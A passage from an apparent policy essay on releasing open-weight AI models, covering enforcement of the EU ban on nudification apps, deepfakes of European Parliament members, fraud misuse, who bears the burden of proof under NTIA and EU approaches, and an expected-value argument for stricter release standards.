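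The amount of abuse the ban prevents will depend on enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but this one will be hard to enforce against small foreign sites. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, 46 of them women, though they found manipulated images still online for only eight. They want the EU to hold app stores, payment companies and web hosts responsible too, and to act against the misuse of open-weight models.

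None of these bans covers fraud, where a forbidden product would be much harder to define because a model that translates a scammer's messages can also translate a tenant's letters to a landlord. The decision to release a text generator therefore depends more on the estimate, and the evidence on added losses is poor. Withholding such a model would deprive many honest users of it to stop an unknown number of scams, so measures aimed at payments or fake accounts may well prevent more harm with less burden on honest users.

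### Who has to prove what

When the data are poor, the outcome often depends on who has to produce the evidence. In July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the US government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict those then available. It would consider intervening once "the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* describes this threshold as relatively high. It puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. By contrast, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft advises developers to leave a larger margin of safety when a risk is more severe or less certain. The European law goes further for image abuse and counts safeguards as adequate only if they demonstrably work.

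The stakes in a particular case can suggest how strong the evidence should be. In the image editor example, suppose a study has ruled out the lowest figure, so the number of victims is either 200 or 600. Compared with hosting, publishing safeguarded weights would gain $1 million a year if the number is 200 and lose $7 million if it is 600. Publishing is better only if the chance of 600 is below one in eight, so a developer needs stronger evidence than a judgment that 600 is unlikely.

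The standard for releasing weights should be even higher because publication cannot be reversed, and the losses may continue for years. A rule that permits release until somebody proves harm also discourages developers from collecting data. Victims and outside researchers cannot see who misuses a model, but its developer can at least test it, fine-tune it and study requests to a hosted version.

A strict burden of proof also has drawbacks. Kamachee and colleagues note that releasing a model in stages is harder for academics and small developers than for large companies. Nobody can prove that a model will never hurt anyone, so requiring such proof would amount to banning open weights. It would make more sense to require the most evidence for a release that gives the public a new ability, such as the first open model that turns one photograph into a convincing video, and less for a near-copy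 of an existing model.

Developers also have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. CDT and Data & Society, two American nonprofits that commented on the first draft of the guidelines, want developers to publish how they decide this and to consult the groups most likely to suffer from misuse. People in those groups may notice side effects that engineers miss. For example, automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate share of pictures of LGBTQ+ people, so a safeguard meant to protect them could make the model worse at depicting them in ordinary scenes.
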